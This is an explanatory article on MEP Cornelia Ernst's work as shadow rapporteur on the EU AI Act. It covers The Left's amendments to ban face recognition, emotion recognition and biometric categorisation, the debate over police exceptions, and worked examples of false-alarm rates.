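# Cornelia Ernst and the campaign to ban biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

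## Ernst's role and the dispute over face recognition in public

Cornelia Ernst, born in East Germany in 1956, is a politician from the left-wing party Die Linke who sat in the European Parliament from 2009 until July 2024. In her last term she negotiated the Artificial Intelligence Act on behalf of The Left, the smallest of Parliament's seven political groups. The Act is an EU law that bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others. One of the most disputed issues was the use of cameras that recognise people in public places. Ernst and allies in several other groups wanted to ban them. Most national governments and much of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, wanted to let police use them in serious cases.

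### How remote biometric identification works

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a reference database. In face recognition, a camera films a place and software finds each face in the picture. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers designed to be similar for two photographs of the same person. The software compares this template with those in the database, which may hold a few dozen wanted people or millions of photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes the match threshold, which the operator chooses, the system reports a match. Usually an officer then looks at the two pictures and decides what to do.

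Raising the threshold reduces the number of strangers flagged, but the system then misses more of the people the police are looking for. Because strangers far outnumber people on the watchlist, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical station, cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, ten of them on the watchlist, and the system wrongly flags one stranger in a thousand. Even if it catches all ten, it also raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly ten alerts in eleven are wrong. If it wrongly flagged only one stranger in ten thousand, about half the alerts would still be wrong. Members of the European Parliament warned in *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), a resolution on which Ernst also worked, that false alerts can far outnumber correct ones even when the false positive rate is small.

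Note that the system has to scan all 100,000 faces to look for the ten. Better accuracy does nothing about that.

Real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) runs the search while people walk past, so that police can stop someone on the spot. Post RBI runs the same matching later on stored recordings, so police can, for example, go back to last month's footage of a demonstration and work out who was there.

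Unlocking a phone with a face, or passing an automatic passport gate, is a much narrower operation called verification. The software compares one face with one stored picture to check that a person is who they claim to be. Biometric categorisation needs no database of known people. It uses bodily or behavioural data to sort people into groups or infer traits such as sex or ethnic origin, so it can single someone out without identifying them.

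### Ernst's work in Parliament

Ernst came to the subject through home affairs. She sat on the home affairs committee of the state parliament of Saxony, and from 2009 she was a member of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE), which deals with policing, borders, asylum and data protection. Parltrack's *37 Shadow reports of Cornelia ERNST*, a list in an online database of parliamentary records, includes laws on electronic evidence, terrorist content online, private communications and the search for child abuse material. Its entries for April and May 2023 alone cover the AI Act, the asylum and migration regulation, the screening of people at the EU's external borders and the inquiry into Pegasus.

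Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and copies its contents. Parliament's committee of inquiry into such spyware started work in April 2022. The Dutch liberal Sophie in 't Veld wrote its report, and Ernst followed it for The Left. According to the European Parliament's *Spyware*, the committee concluded that governments and others had used such tools to monitor, intimidate and discredit opponents, journalists and civil society. It recommended strict conditions on the use of spyware, a milder remedy than Ernst's side sought for face recognition. Parltrack's *Activities of Cornelia ERNST related to 2022/2077(INI)* lists her as a speaker in the plenary debate on the inquiry on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act.

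Ernst was a shadow rapporteur on both files. The rapporteur leads Parliament's work on a text, writes the draft report and runs the negotiations. Each of the other groups appoints a shadow, who attends those negotiations, tables amendments, helps to write the compromise texts and advises the group how to vote. A shadow cannot decide what goes into the draft and has no veto, so a rapporteur who can find a majority elsewhere can ignore the shadow's objections. The Left held fewer than 40 of 705 seats, so rapporteurs seldom needed its votes, and its shadows got results mainly when larger groups wanted the same thing.

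The AI Act had two rapporteurs because LIBE shared it with the internal market committee (IMCO). Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for LIBE. The Left's shadow rapporteurs were Ernst in LIBE and Kateřina Konečná, a Czech Communist, in IMCO.

The two rapporteurs differed on police AI, and Benifei was the easier partner for a shadow rapporteur who wanted a ban. In a debate in October 2021, he said that Europe had no room for mass biometric surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*. Tudorache was more hopeful in the same debate. Mangin's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* quotes him calling technology a tool to be improved "until it is good enough to serve our values".

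### The resolution of October 2021

That debate concerned a resolution on AI in criminal law, which had no legal force but was the first big test of how Parliament would vote on face recognition cameras. The Bulgarian social democrat Petar Vitanov was the rapporteur, and Ernst was again the shadow rapporteur for The Left. Parltrack's *Activities of Cornelia ERNST related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists 38 amendments under her name, all dated 20 July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. These amendments are the best evidence of what she wanted at that stage.

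Vitanov's draft had called for a moratorium on police use of face recognition until the technology met fundamental-rights standards. Amendment 187, Ernst's most important amendment here, called instead for an EU-wide ban on live face recognition by the police, and on automated recognition in public spaces of gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and similar signals. Parliament's final resolution has a permanent prohibition on recognising those other features in publicly accessible spaces, but only a moratorium on police systems that identify faces, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. Members therefore took a harder line on features such as gait than on faces, which is strange given that face recognition was the technique police forces were already using.

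The moratorium would not last as long as Ernst's ban, but it covered more. Her ban covered live face recognition, while the moratorium covered any police face recognition used for identification, from stored pictures as well as live cameras.

The choice between a ban and a moratorium reflects a disagreement about what is wrong with the cameras. If the problem is that they make mistakes, and make more of them with some groups of people than with others, a moratorium makes sense until the mistakes are fixed. But greater accuracy makes things worse if the problem is that the state can identify anybody who walks down a street. Ernst used both arguments in her amendments. In one, she warned that errors in criminal justice have dramatic consequences. In another, she insisted that the matter was more than a technical question of accuracy, because it involved a political decision about what policing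 is for. In a third, she asserted a right "not to be identified at all", unless the law requires it for compelling and legitimate public interests.

Only the second argument supports a permanent ban. Birgit Sippel, a German social democrat on LIBE, drew that conclusion at a later event on the AI Act, saying that even error-free systems would be unacceptable. At the same event, Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, read out a statement from Ernst. His *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes the event.

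Much of this language reached the final resolution. It includes the right not to be identified, almost word for word, and the idea from another of Ernst's amendments that modern criminal law reacts to offences after the fact and does not treat everyone as a potential offender who needs watching. Several members often table the same wording, so the match does not prove that Ernst's amendments were the source. Parliament did not adopt her proposed ban on systems meant to detect emotions or deception from a face, and only called their scientific validity contested. It also kept a reference to the "great opportunities" of AI in law enforcement, where she had tried to change "great" to "some".

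LIBE approved the report in June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. Before the plenary vote in October, the EPP tabled three amendments. The first would have replaced the report's opposition to predictive policing with a call for "the utmost caution", and the second would have replaced the moratorium on face recognition with a call for better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight. In the third, as Computer Weekly described it, the EPP wanted to allow AI-enabled mass surveillance where it was strictly necessary for very specific objectives, with a judge's prior authorisation and limits of time and place.

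Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, argued that criminals had moved online and that it was too easy to demand bans without thinking of the officers who have to deal with those criminals. Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, tended to agree. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported that she cited the quick arrest of suspects in the murder of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, which she credited to "smart, digital technology". That phrase could cover many things besides face recognition, so the example supports police technology in general more than it supports cameras that identify passers-by.

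Members rejected all three amendments on 5 October. They voted 403 to 259, with 30 abstentions, to keep the passage about mass surveillance. Breyer, who campaigned for the ban, gave these figures to the trade publication Biometric Update, which reported them in *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. The European Parliament's summary gives the final vote on the whole resolution, dated 6 October, as 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. Rogal reported that all but seven EPP members voted against the resolution, while the social democrats, the liberals of Renew Europe and the Greens voted for it without exception.

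The final text also asks for an end to police use of private face databases, such as that of the American company Clearview AI, a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens, and compulsory fundamental-rights assessments before the police or courts use an AI system. But the passage that survived the 403–259 vote is narrower than the headlines about a ban on face recognition suggested. The European Parliament called for a ban on biometric processing by law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". This wording leaves open whether the ban would cover a camera looking for one kidnapper. Ernst's side could argue that it would, because the camera scans everyone who passes, while a supporter of the police could disagree because it reports only one person. Members with quite different views could therefore vote for the passage, and an actual law would have to settle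 the question.

### The Commission's proposal and the timetable

The Commission had already published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would prohibit a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and techniques that manipulate people in harmful ways, and allow a longer list of high-risk systems on conditions such as testing, logging and human oversight. It would ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, except in certain serious cases, and treat other RBI as high-risk.

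That same month 40 members of Parliament had written to the Commission asking for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal*, a press release on the answer, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended face surveillance by citing the need to find missing children and criminal suspects. A Commission reply dated 10 May, which the German Green Rasmus Andresen published in *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021), called the "unconditional" use of RBI in public particularly intrusive. The Commission objected only to police using the cameras without conditions, while its critics objected to the cameras themselves.

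Benifei later criticized the proposed ban because it did not cover private spaces or recognition after the fact, and because it had exceptions for some criminal investigations. The lack of a ban on recognition after the fact is probably the largest gap, since police could record footage and search it later without breaking the ban. Benifei also disliked the rules for high-risk systems, which he thought left too much of the checking to the companies that develop them.

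After the Commission proposes an EU law, Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, each work out a position, and then both have to approve the same text. In Parliament, members of the IMCO and LIBE committees tabled their amendments to the AI Act in 2022. The rapporteurs and shadows spent the rest of that year and the spring of 2023 turning them into compromise amendments negotiated between the political groups. Once a committee adopts a compromise, the individual amendments it covers fall without a vote. For a small group, the negotiations therefore matter more than the vote, because an amendment left out of a compromise may never come before the committee.

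The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, could begin only after both had done so. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted the final law in 2024.

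## What The Left's amendments would have banned

Parltrack credits Ernst with 401 amendments to the AI Act, more than on any other law she worked on. Members tabled about 3,000 and debated them on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe. The European Parliament's (2022) minutes of that meeting list Ernst as The Left's speaker for both committees.

The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated 8 May, lists the sponsors of each amendment. Ernst signed every amendment from The Left to Article 3 (definitions) and Article 5 (prohibitions). Most also carry the names of Konečná, the Basque member Pernando Barrena Arza and the Greek member Elena Kountoura. Ernst's signature is good evidence that she supported these amendments, but only weak evidence that she wrote them, because her name never comes first.

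The texts are in Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Parltrack runs deleted and added words together, so seeing what changed requires comparing each amendment with the Commission's proposal. Many of the amendments change recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its articles. Courts use recitals as guidance, but recitals cannot override an article.

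### The ban on remote identification

Amendment 1238 contains the ban itself. In it, Ernst and the other three deleted "real-time", the limit to law enforcement and the clause allowing three kinds of exception from the Commission's ban on real-time RBI. They also added a ban on selling or putting into service any RBI system that is used, or "may be used", in publicly accessible or online spaces.

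The ban on sales would have reached further than the ban on use. Under the ban on use, an employer could still have run RBI on a factory floor, because offices and factories do not normally count as publicly accessible. But hardly any supplier could have sold the employer a system, because nearly any system that works in a factory would also work in a railway station.

In the committees' voting order, The Left's amendment 1238 comes after a version from the liberal Sophie in 't Veld and two colleagues, and before those of the Greens and the social democrats. Parliament normally votes first on the text that departs furthest from the original, so the officials who drew up the order seem to have thought The Left's ban one of the widest. Amendment 1230, from three Swedish members of the EPP, would have deleted the Commission's ban.

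### Recordings, private users and online spaces

In recital 33, the Commission classed remote biometric identification (RBI) as high-risk because technical errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. Konečná's amendment 550 used the same reasoning to say that both real-time and post RBI should be "prohibited". That reasoning doesn't support a ban well, since errors alone justify no more than a moratorium. Breyer's parallel amendment 551, which appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, added that RBI systems "undermine the essence of fundamental rights", an objection that would still hold if they were perfectly accurate.

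Breyer also made the better case for including recordings in the ban. In amendment 449 he called post RBI a "surveillance time machine", because the police could use it to trace somebody's movements and contacts back over an indefinite period. A live search finds only people already on a watchlist.

In recital 18, the Commission justified treating the two differently by arguing that live matching leaves "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections". An officer who gets a wrong match from a recording has time to discover the mistake before arresting anyone. But that extra time does not protect people whom the software identifies correctly from being traced.

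Covering both kinds would also have avoided arguments about timing. The Commission defined real-time RBI as matching without "a significant delay" and warned against using "minor delays" to get round the rules, but did not specify how long a significant delay was. A police force that searched its footage an hour later could have argued that the ban did not apply.

The Left's amendments would have removed the limit to law enforcement, so the ban would have applied to shops, football clubs and transport companies as well as the police. The Commission's ban did not cover these businesses, or public authorities that used the cameras for other purposes. Their systems would have been classed as high-risk, and data protection law would have continued to apply.

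Amendment 1320, which Ernst signed, would have separately banned RBI in "migration management, border surveillance and humanitarian aid". The separate ban was probably necessary, because refugee camps and closed strips of land along borders are often not open to the public, and the main ban on use would not have covered them in those cases.

The drafting is weakest on online spaces. Konečná's amendment 453 added the words "or online" to the recital on why live identification is intrusive. An online search might mean comparing a photograph of a protester with pictures on social media, or matching the faces in a livestream. But amendment 1238 mentions online spaces only in its ban on sales. Its ban on use covers "publicly accessible spaces", which the Commission's Article 3 defined as physical places.

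Konečná's amendment 384 added online spaces to the recital that explains the term. The Greens tabled an amendment to the definition itself, but nobody from The Left did. Since an article prevails over a recital, a police force that already owned the software could probably have kept using it online.

Two other bans that Ernst signed would have narrowed this gap. Amendments 1309 and 1333 would have banned building or expanding a face database by "untargeted or generalised scraping" of social media or security camera footage. Amendments 1312 and 1330 would have banned law enforcement from using private face databases. A company like Clearview AI would then have had no lawful way to collect its pictures and no lawful police customers in the EU, however the law defined a space.

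### How the definitions set the reach

The scope of a ban on "remote biometric identification" depends on how the law defines each of those words. The Commission did not precisely define "at a distance". In amendment 457, Konečná defined it as far enough away that the system can "scan multiple persons in its field of view". This definition covers a camera over a doorway, which can scan several people at once, but not a passport gate that photographs one traveller at a time.

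Under the same recital, an operator could not escape the ban by putting up a warning notice or by pre-enrolment, which means registering people's faces in advance. A football club's season-ticket holders may have agreed to be enrolled, for example, but the camera at the turnstiles also scans everybody who has not. Breyer's amendment 373 has almost the same sentence, so the wording probably circulated among supporters of a ban.

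The Commission defined remote biometric identification (RBI) systems as AI systems "for the purpose of" identifying people at a distance. Amendments 1054 and 1058, by Ernst and her co-signatories, would have changed this to systems "capable of" doing so. Because the seller largely decides what a product is for, a company could market video software for finding lost luggage, with face matching included but switched off, and argue under the Commission's wording that it was not selling an RBI system. That argument would fail under the amended wording because the software could still identify people.

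Amendment 1058 also listed any "data repository" alongside the reference database, so even a collection of photographs would count. It seems to drop the Commission's condition that the user has no "prior knowledge" of whether the person will be present. Under that condition, police who expected a suspect at a rally could have claimed that their search was not RBI.

Read literally, the capability test in amendment 1238 would have banned the sale of glasses that tell a blind wearer which friends are in a café, because the glasses can identify people at a distance and the wearer may use them in public. The amendment has no exception for such aids. The Act would not have regulated the wearer's private use of the glasses.

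The most technical change concerns "biometrics-based data". EU law defines biometric data as data from the technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" unique identification. A face recognition template meets this definition, but an estimate of skin tone or walking speed may not, because thousands of people share it. The Commission defined emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems as ones that use biometric data, so a developer could argue that a system using only less specific data, such as skin tone or walking speed, was neither.

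Ernst signed amendments 1025 and 1026, which define biometrics-based data as bodily or behavioural data that "may or may not" identify a person uniquely. Konečná's amendments 367 and 368 explain the term in a recital and add that it leaves the existing definition of biometric data unchanged. Without that addition, a company might have argued that data in the new class no longer counted as biometric and so fell outside stricter data protection rules.

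### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The Commission's proposal would have let companies and authorities use emotion recognition if they told people about it, and would have treated police and border uses as high-risk. The Left's amendments 1031 and 1032 would have widened the definition to include thoughts and states of mind such as "deception" and "trustworthiness", so it would have covered lie detectors. The Left also tabled three versions of a ban, and Ernst signed all of them. Amendments 1321 and 1337 would have banned emotion recognition outright. Amendment 1293 would have banned it except for health, research or "other exceptional purposes", with the person's informed consent. Amendment 1294 would have banned only its use by police and other public authorities.

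The Left proposed two kinds of ban on biometric categorisation. Amendments 1326 and 1339 would have banned its use in publicly accessible spaces, workplaces and educational settings, whatever the categories. Amendment 1327 would have banned the sale and use anywhere of systems that sort people by protected characteristics or infer those characteristics. These included sex, ethnic origin, migration status, trade union membership and disability, as well as every other ground of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the sensitive data listed in data protection law.

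In Konečná's amendment 461, labelling someone "suspicious" or "not-suspicious" is enough to count as sorting, and so is placing their skin on a numerical scale.

Amendment 1327 is much too broad as written. It covers "other AI systems" as well as biometric ones, and health data are sensitive data under data protection law. Software that looks for signs of disease in a scan infers a health condition, so it would be banned under a literal reading. The same reading would stop a researcher from sorting test photographs by skin type to find out whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with darker skin. Members table amendments as opening positions, and negotiators could have added exceptions, but The Left's text has none. Parliament kept a ban on categorisation by sensitive characteristics in June 2023, as Pingen reported in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023).

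Konečná's amendment 1406 would also have let the Commission add new practices to the list of prohibitions without a new law, for instance where a system violated human dignity or where no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. The Commission had proposed such a power only for the high-risk list.

### A shop camera under both texts

Suppose a clothing chain puts a camera above a shop door. Its software detects each customer's face, estimates their apparent ethnicity and chooses an advertisement to match, which appears on a screen. The software has no database of faces and keeps no pictures, so it cannot recognise returning customers.

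The Commission's ban on remote biometric identification does not apply, because the chain is not a law-enforcement body and the software identifies nobody. The software may still count as biometric categorisation, since the Commission's definition lists ethnic origin as a category. But the categorisation must be based on biometric data, and the chain can argue that a skin tone and a few rough measurements would not single anyone out. A regulator could reply that the software starts from a picture of a face, and that the definition of biometric data gives facial images as an example.

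The outcome makes little difference to the chain's duties. If the chain is right, it has none under this part of the Act. If the regulator is right, the chain has to inform its customers, and a notice by the door would probably be enough. The Commission did not put such a system on its high-risk list, so the chain would not need to test it for bias or keep logs.

Under The Left's text, the chain's argument about data would fail, because biometrics-based data need not identify anyone. Amendments 1326 and 1339 would ban the camera because a shop is a publicly accessible space. Amendment 1327 would ban it because it sorts people by ethnic origin, and that ban would apply even in a private members' club. Amendment 1238 would also apply if the software has a face-matching function, even one the chain never switches on, because the software is still "capable of" identifying people.

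Other EU laws might stop the shop anyway. Data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, and a 2000 directive forbids ethnic discrimination in the supply of goods and services. But customers can hardly complain about sorting they never learn about, whereas a ban on sale would have put the burden on the supplier.

Neither The Left's ban for public places nor amendment 1327 would cover a camera that only counts heads. The Left's ban would cover a camera that sorts customers by hair colour and infers nothing else from it, but amendment 1327 would not. Both would cover a till that estimates whether someone buying beer is under 18, since age is a protected ground in the Charter. Many people would be happy with that till but object to the ethnicity camera.

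### Why there are two versions of so many amendments

Most of the pairs have no meaningful differences. Amendments 457 and 458 have the same text apart from spacing and the spelling of "pre-enrolment", and the voting list marks the two outright bans on emotion recognition as identical. Typically, Barrena Arza's name comes first on one version and Konečná's on the other. Probably two offices each submitted a batch and the group's members signed both.

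Sometimes the difference is real. Ernst signed both Amendment 1108, which defines social scoring as the rating of "EU citizens", and Amendment 1109, which has "persons" instead. The wording in 1108 would have left out refugees and most other migrants, who are at the centre of much of her other work.

Other pairs of amendments look like a first choice and a fallback. Konečná's amendment 452 declares live police identification "prohibited", while 453 only extends the recital to online spaces. Her amendment 485 deletes the recital under which a judge or another independent authority could permit police to use the cameras, but 488 keeps it and extends it to online spaces.

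Ernst signed amendments 1374 and 1392, which keep that permission procedure in Article 5 and also apply it online. Unlike the Greens, the social democrats and a group of liberals, The Left did not propose deleting the procedure, although its ban would have left the procedure with nothing to regulate. According to the voting list, 1374 and 1392 would fall if the committees voted for deletion, so they mattered only if the exceptions for police survived.

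## The case against exemptions for police and security bodies

The Commission's ban on real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) had three exceptions for the police. They could use RBI to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, and against certain threats to life or physical safety or a terrorist attack. They could also use it to look for perpetrators or suspects of offences on the EU's list for the European arrest warrant, if national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years.

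The third exception is much wider than the other two. Its list of 32 kinds of offence includes murder, kidnapping and terrorism, but also fraud, forging official documents and helping people to enter a country illegally. Because the three-year test applies to the maximum sentence, an offence can pass it even if courts usually impose a fine. The Commission kept all 32 even though it admitted, in a recital that Parltrack reproduces, that live identification would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" for the different offences.

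Under the Commission's proposal, police would have needed permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they could start at once and request permission "during or after the use". The recital limits urgency to cases where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission first, but Article 5 requires only a "duly justified situation of urgency", which could be read more loosely. The proposal did not specify what should happen to the matches from an urgent search if the judge or authority then refused permission.

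The exceptions would have applied only in member states that passed a law allowing them, and each state could allow fewer exceptions or none. Each search would also have needed limits on its duration and area, though the Commission set no maximum for either.

### What Ernst wanted to delete

Ernst and Barrena Arza tabled amendments to delete the first two exceptions, and Konečná and Kountoura joined them in proposing to delete the third. The European Parliament's voting list includes identical amendments on all three from outside The Left, tabled by the Greens and by groups of members that included both rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache.

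The Greens and three Swedish members of the EPP both proposed deleting the paragraph on authorisation, but with opposite aims. The Greens wanted a complete ban, which would have left no police use to authorise. The Swedes had also proposed deleting the ban itself, so police could have used the technology without permission.

Ernst also objected to exemptions in Article 2, which determines whom the Act covers. These exemptions go further than the exceptions in Article 5, because a body outside the Act escapes its rules on testing and logging as well as its bans. Amendments 865 and 866, which only Ernst and Barrena Arza signed, would have deleted the exemption for military AI. The Greens and Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed the same.

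In the recital, the Commission excluded systems "exclusively developed or used for military purposes". Because of the "or", a company that developed face recognition only for an army could argue that its system stayed outside the Act even after a police force bought it. But changing "or" to "and" would have fixed that, and the EU treaties leave most of defence and national security to the member states anyway. Ernst seems to have accepted some of this. Under Amendment 873, which she also signed, the Act could exempt AI used only for national security, but EU law would continue to apply to everything else that law covers.

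Amendment 880 would have deleted the Commission's exemption for non-EU authorities and international organisations that used AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state. Under such an agreement, police in an EU country might send footage of a demonstration to an American agency, which would run a biometric search and send back a name. Even if the Act banned such searches, as The Left wanted, the exemption could have let European police get the result this way. Social democrats, Greens, two liberals and four far-right members tabled the same deletion. The EU could hardly inspect a foreign police agency, so the deletion would have worked mainly by restricting what European forces could ask for and accept.

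In border control, the Commission treated lie detectors and risk assessments of visa and asylum applicants as high-risk systems. Amendment 1301, which Ernst signed, would have banned authorities from using AI to profile migrants or to judge whether they posed a security, health or immigration risk. The only exception was for finding out who needed care and support. Amendments 1324 and 1335 would have banned forecasts of people's movements if the forecasts served to stop migration or could foreseeably lead to that. This ban would have been hard to enforce, because different offices can use the same forecast to decide how many beds to prepare or where to send patrols.

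The Left proposed banning remote identification in humanitarian aid. Outside Parliament, Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, raised a similar concern, arguing that aid organisations sometimes treat biometric identification as a "silver bullet" without properly assessing the risks. Someone who needs food also can't easily refuse a scan.

Ernst also signed amendments to ban predictive policing. Amendments 1302 and 1331 would have covered predictions about places as well as people, so police could not have used AI to work out which streets were likely to have burglaries. The Commission's high-risk list had included police systems that predict crime by profiling people.

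### Ernst's reasons and von der Leyen's reply

Few of Ernst's words on these exemptions are on record. Ten members from several political groups, including Benifei, hosted an event in Parliament at which Patrick Breyer read out her statement, and 20 organisations from the Reclaim Your Face coalition attended. It took place after the German coalition agreement of late 2021, which one speaker mentioned, and before Parliament settled its position in spring 2023. Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* quotes several speakers at length, but not Ernst. Her statement was short, since the next contribution in the audio recording starts only 94 seconds after hers.

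The fullest argument Ernst signed is the letter that 40 members sent to the Commission on 15 April 2021, which Rasmus Andresen published with the reply. Breyer signed first and probably drafted it. The letter and his speech at the event contain almost the same sentence about people who feel watched being unable to stand up for their rights.

The members were responding to a leaked draft of the Act, which would have exempted public authorities from a ban on indiscriminate surveillance "in order to safeguard public security". They objected that governments use public security to justify mass surveillance, so the exemption would cover the cases that mattered most. They pointed out that courts had repeatedly annulled laws on bulk data processing, such as the Data Retention Directive, which required telephone companies to store records of everyone's communications. This is a good argument against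 a general exemption for security, but it is weaker against the published proposal, which came out six days later and had the three listed exceptions instead.

The members also feared that rules for police use could "create a new legal basis" for surveillance that data protection law already prohibited. The Commission wrote in a recital that it did not intend this. But under the same recital, the Act regulates live police identification "in an exhaustive manner", in place of the stricter-sounding general rule in the EU's data protection law for police. Konečná's amendment 503 would have added a statement that the Act did not weaken existing protections.

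Von der Leyen replied on 10 May. She agreed that mass surveillance could have a chilling effect on democracy, but wrote that the technology could also help visually impaired people, find missing children and counter "a specific and imminent terrorist threat". She listed the conditions on police use and added that outside assessors would have to check every remote biometric identification system in advance. A "4-eyes" rule would require two people to confirm a match.

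Patrick Breyer answered that aids for visually impaired people were not the surveillance the members wanted to ban. That was fair in 2021, although The Left's amendment a year later would have banned the sale of some of those aids. He also complained, correctly, that von der Leyen had not given a single example of face surveillance finding a missing child or a terrorist. The case for the exceptions needed one, but the lack of examples in a short letter is weak evidence that none existed.

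### False alarms

The argument from error is stronger against some of the three exceptions than others, because the number of false alarms depends on how many people the police are looking for.

At a hypothetical station, cameras scan 100,000 people a day, and the software wrongly matches a stranger with any given picture on the watchlist once in a million comparisons. With one picture on the list, it flags a stranger about once every ten days. With 1,000 pictures, it makes 100 million comparisons a day and flags about 100 strangers. In this example, the software never misses anyone on the list, and each listed person has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing through the station on a given day, unless the police have a lead.

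| Search | Correct alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing child, no lead | 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% |
| One missing child, with a lead that makes it an even chance the child will pass through | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 1,000 suspects, no leads | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Without a lead, ten alerts in eleven are wrong whether the police are looking for one person or a thousand. The size of the search still matters a great deal, because officers would mistakenly approach one person every ten days in the first case and 100 people every day in the second. If the police have good reason to expect the child at this station, most alerts are correct. Von der Leyen's reply required "clear indications" and limits in time and space, which favour this kind of search. Error is therefore a strong objection to the third exception, but not to a well-founded search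 for a single child.

Breyer wrote of "error rates (false positives) of up to 99%" without naming a trial, and Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* gives the same figure. It probably means that up to 99% of alerts are wrong, since it is implausible that the software flags 99 strangers out of 100. If the station's system flagged one stranger in a hundred, it would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day alongside the ten correct ones, so 99% of its alerts would be wrong.

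The four-eyes rule, which requires two people to check a match, would catch some of these mistakes before an officer stopped anybody. But in a live search the two people have to decide while the passenger is walking towards the exit.

### Discrimination

Von der Leyen proposed better data and testing to fix software that makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. That is reasonable, but it would not change whom the police look for, or where. If they put most of their cameras in districts where many migrants live, they will catch more people there than elsewhere for the same offences, even if the software makes no mistakes.

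In European Civic Forum's *An die EU-Rechtsgeber*innen*, an appeal to EU lawmakers, 115 signatories including Amnesty International argued that the data behind police systems reflect past discrimination and that the systems entrench it. They wanted a ban on real-time and post remote biometric identification without exceptions, including in border areas and near detention centres for people facing deportation. They also opposed a blanket exclusion for national security, which the Council had added to the Act.

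A camera that reacts only to the faces on a list doesn't correct for any prejudice that influenced who went on the list. A supporter of the police could plausibly argue that it leaves less room for prejudice in the stop itself, because officers already decide whom to stop partly by appearance.

### The effect of being watched

Both sides agreed that constant surveillance can discourage people from protesting, and the Commission gave this as a reason for its own ban. The two sides disagreed about whether a permission procedure would solve the problem.

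Someone on the way to a demonstration can see a camera, but not whether the software is on, whom the police are looking for or whether a judge has approved a search. So anyone who would stay at home for fear that the police might identify them has the same reason to do so on days when there is no search. If the police announced each search, they would also warn the suspect. Neither the 40 members nor von der Leyen cited evidence on how many people stay away, so the size of the effect is a guess.

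This objection is the best support for Sippel's view that even error-free systems would be unacceptable, because it does not depend on the systems making mistakes. An error-free system might deter protesters more, since they could no longer hope that it would miss them.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and her group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, gave a different reason for distrusting the safeguards. She told the event that some EU countries were already working against democratic principles, and that nobody could take democracy for granted. A permission rule protects people only if the authority giving permission is independent. The Pegasus inquiry into governments' use of spyware had given members new reason to worry about that independence.

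### Would the exceptions put cameras everywhere?

Breyer argued that the exceptions were not narrow. Thousands of people are wanted for serious crimes at any time, so in his view the police could justify "permanent and ubiquitous" face surveillance to look for them. The letter Ernst signed does not make as strong a claim.

The first of the two claims, that police need the equipment in place before they need to use it, is largely true. A search for a kidnapped child is most useful in the first few hours, and nobody can equip a large train station in that time. Many stations already have ordinary cameras, so police would mainly need to add software and a link to a database. Police could also keep a few mobile cameras and drive them where needed, but these would cover only a small part of a city.

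The second claim is that the system would run all the time, which would depend on the judges. A strict judge could refuse to let police search a station for someone who might be anywhere in the country. But the Commission did not specify how long each search could last, and 26 two-week permissions would give a station live identification all year. With thousands of suspects to choose from, a willing police force and a lenient authority could easily arrange that. It would be much harder under the first two exceptions, since kidnappings and imminent attacks are rare.

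Most of the objections are strongest against the third exception. Someone worried only about false alarms and permanent use could have deleted it and kept the other two.

### The case for narrow use

The second row of the table is the most difficult case for The Left, which would have banned the search it describes. A child is missing, the police have good reason to think the kidnapper is heading for a particular station, and a judge approves a search there for one afternoon. If the system immediately deletes the data of everyone who does not match, the other passengers lose very little. An officer at the barrier with a photograph does much the same job, but less well.

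The letter comes closest to answering this when it warns against giving up liberty "in a vain attempt to achieve total security". Its signatories were apparently prepared to accept some loss of safety, but they did not discuss a case like this one. The argument about equipment is probably the better answer, because to be ready for that afternoon, a city has to build a system that can identify everyone at any other time.

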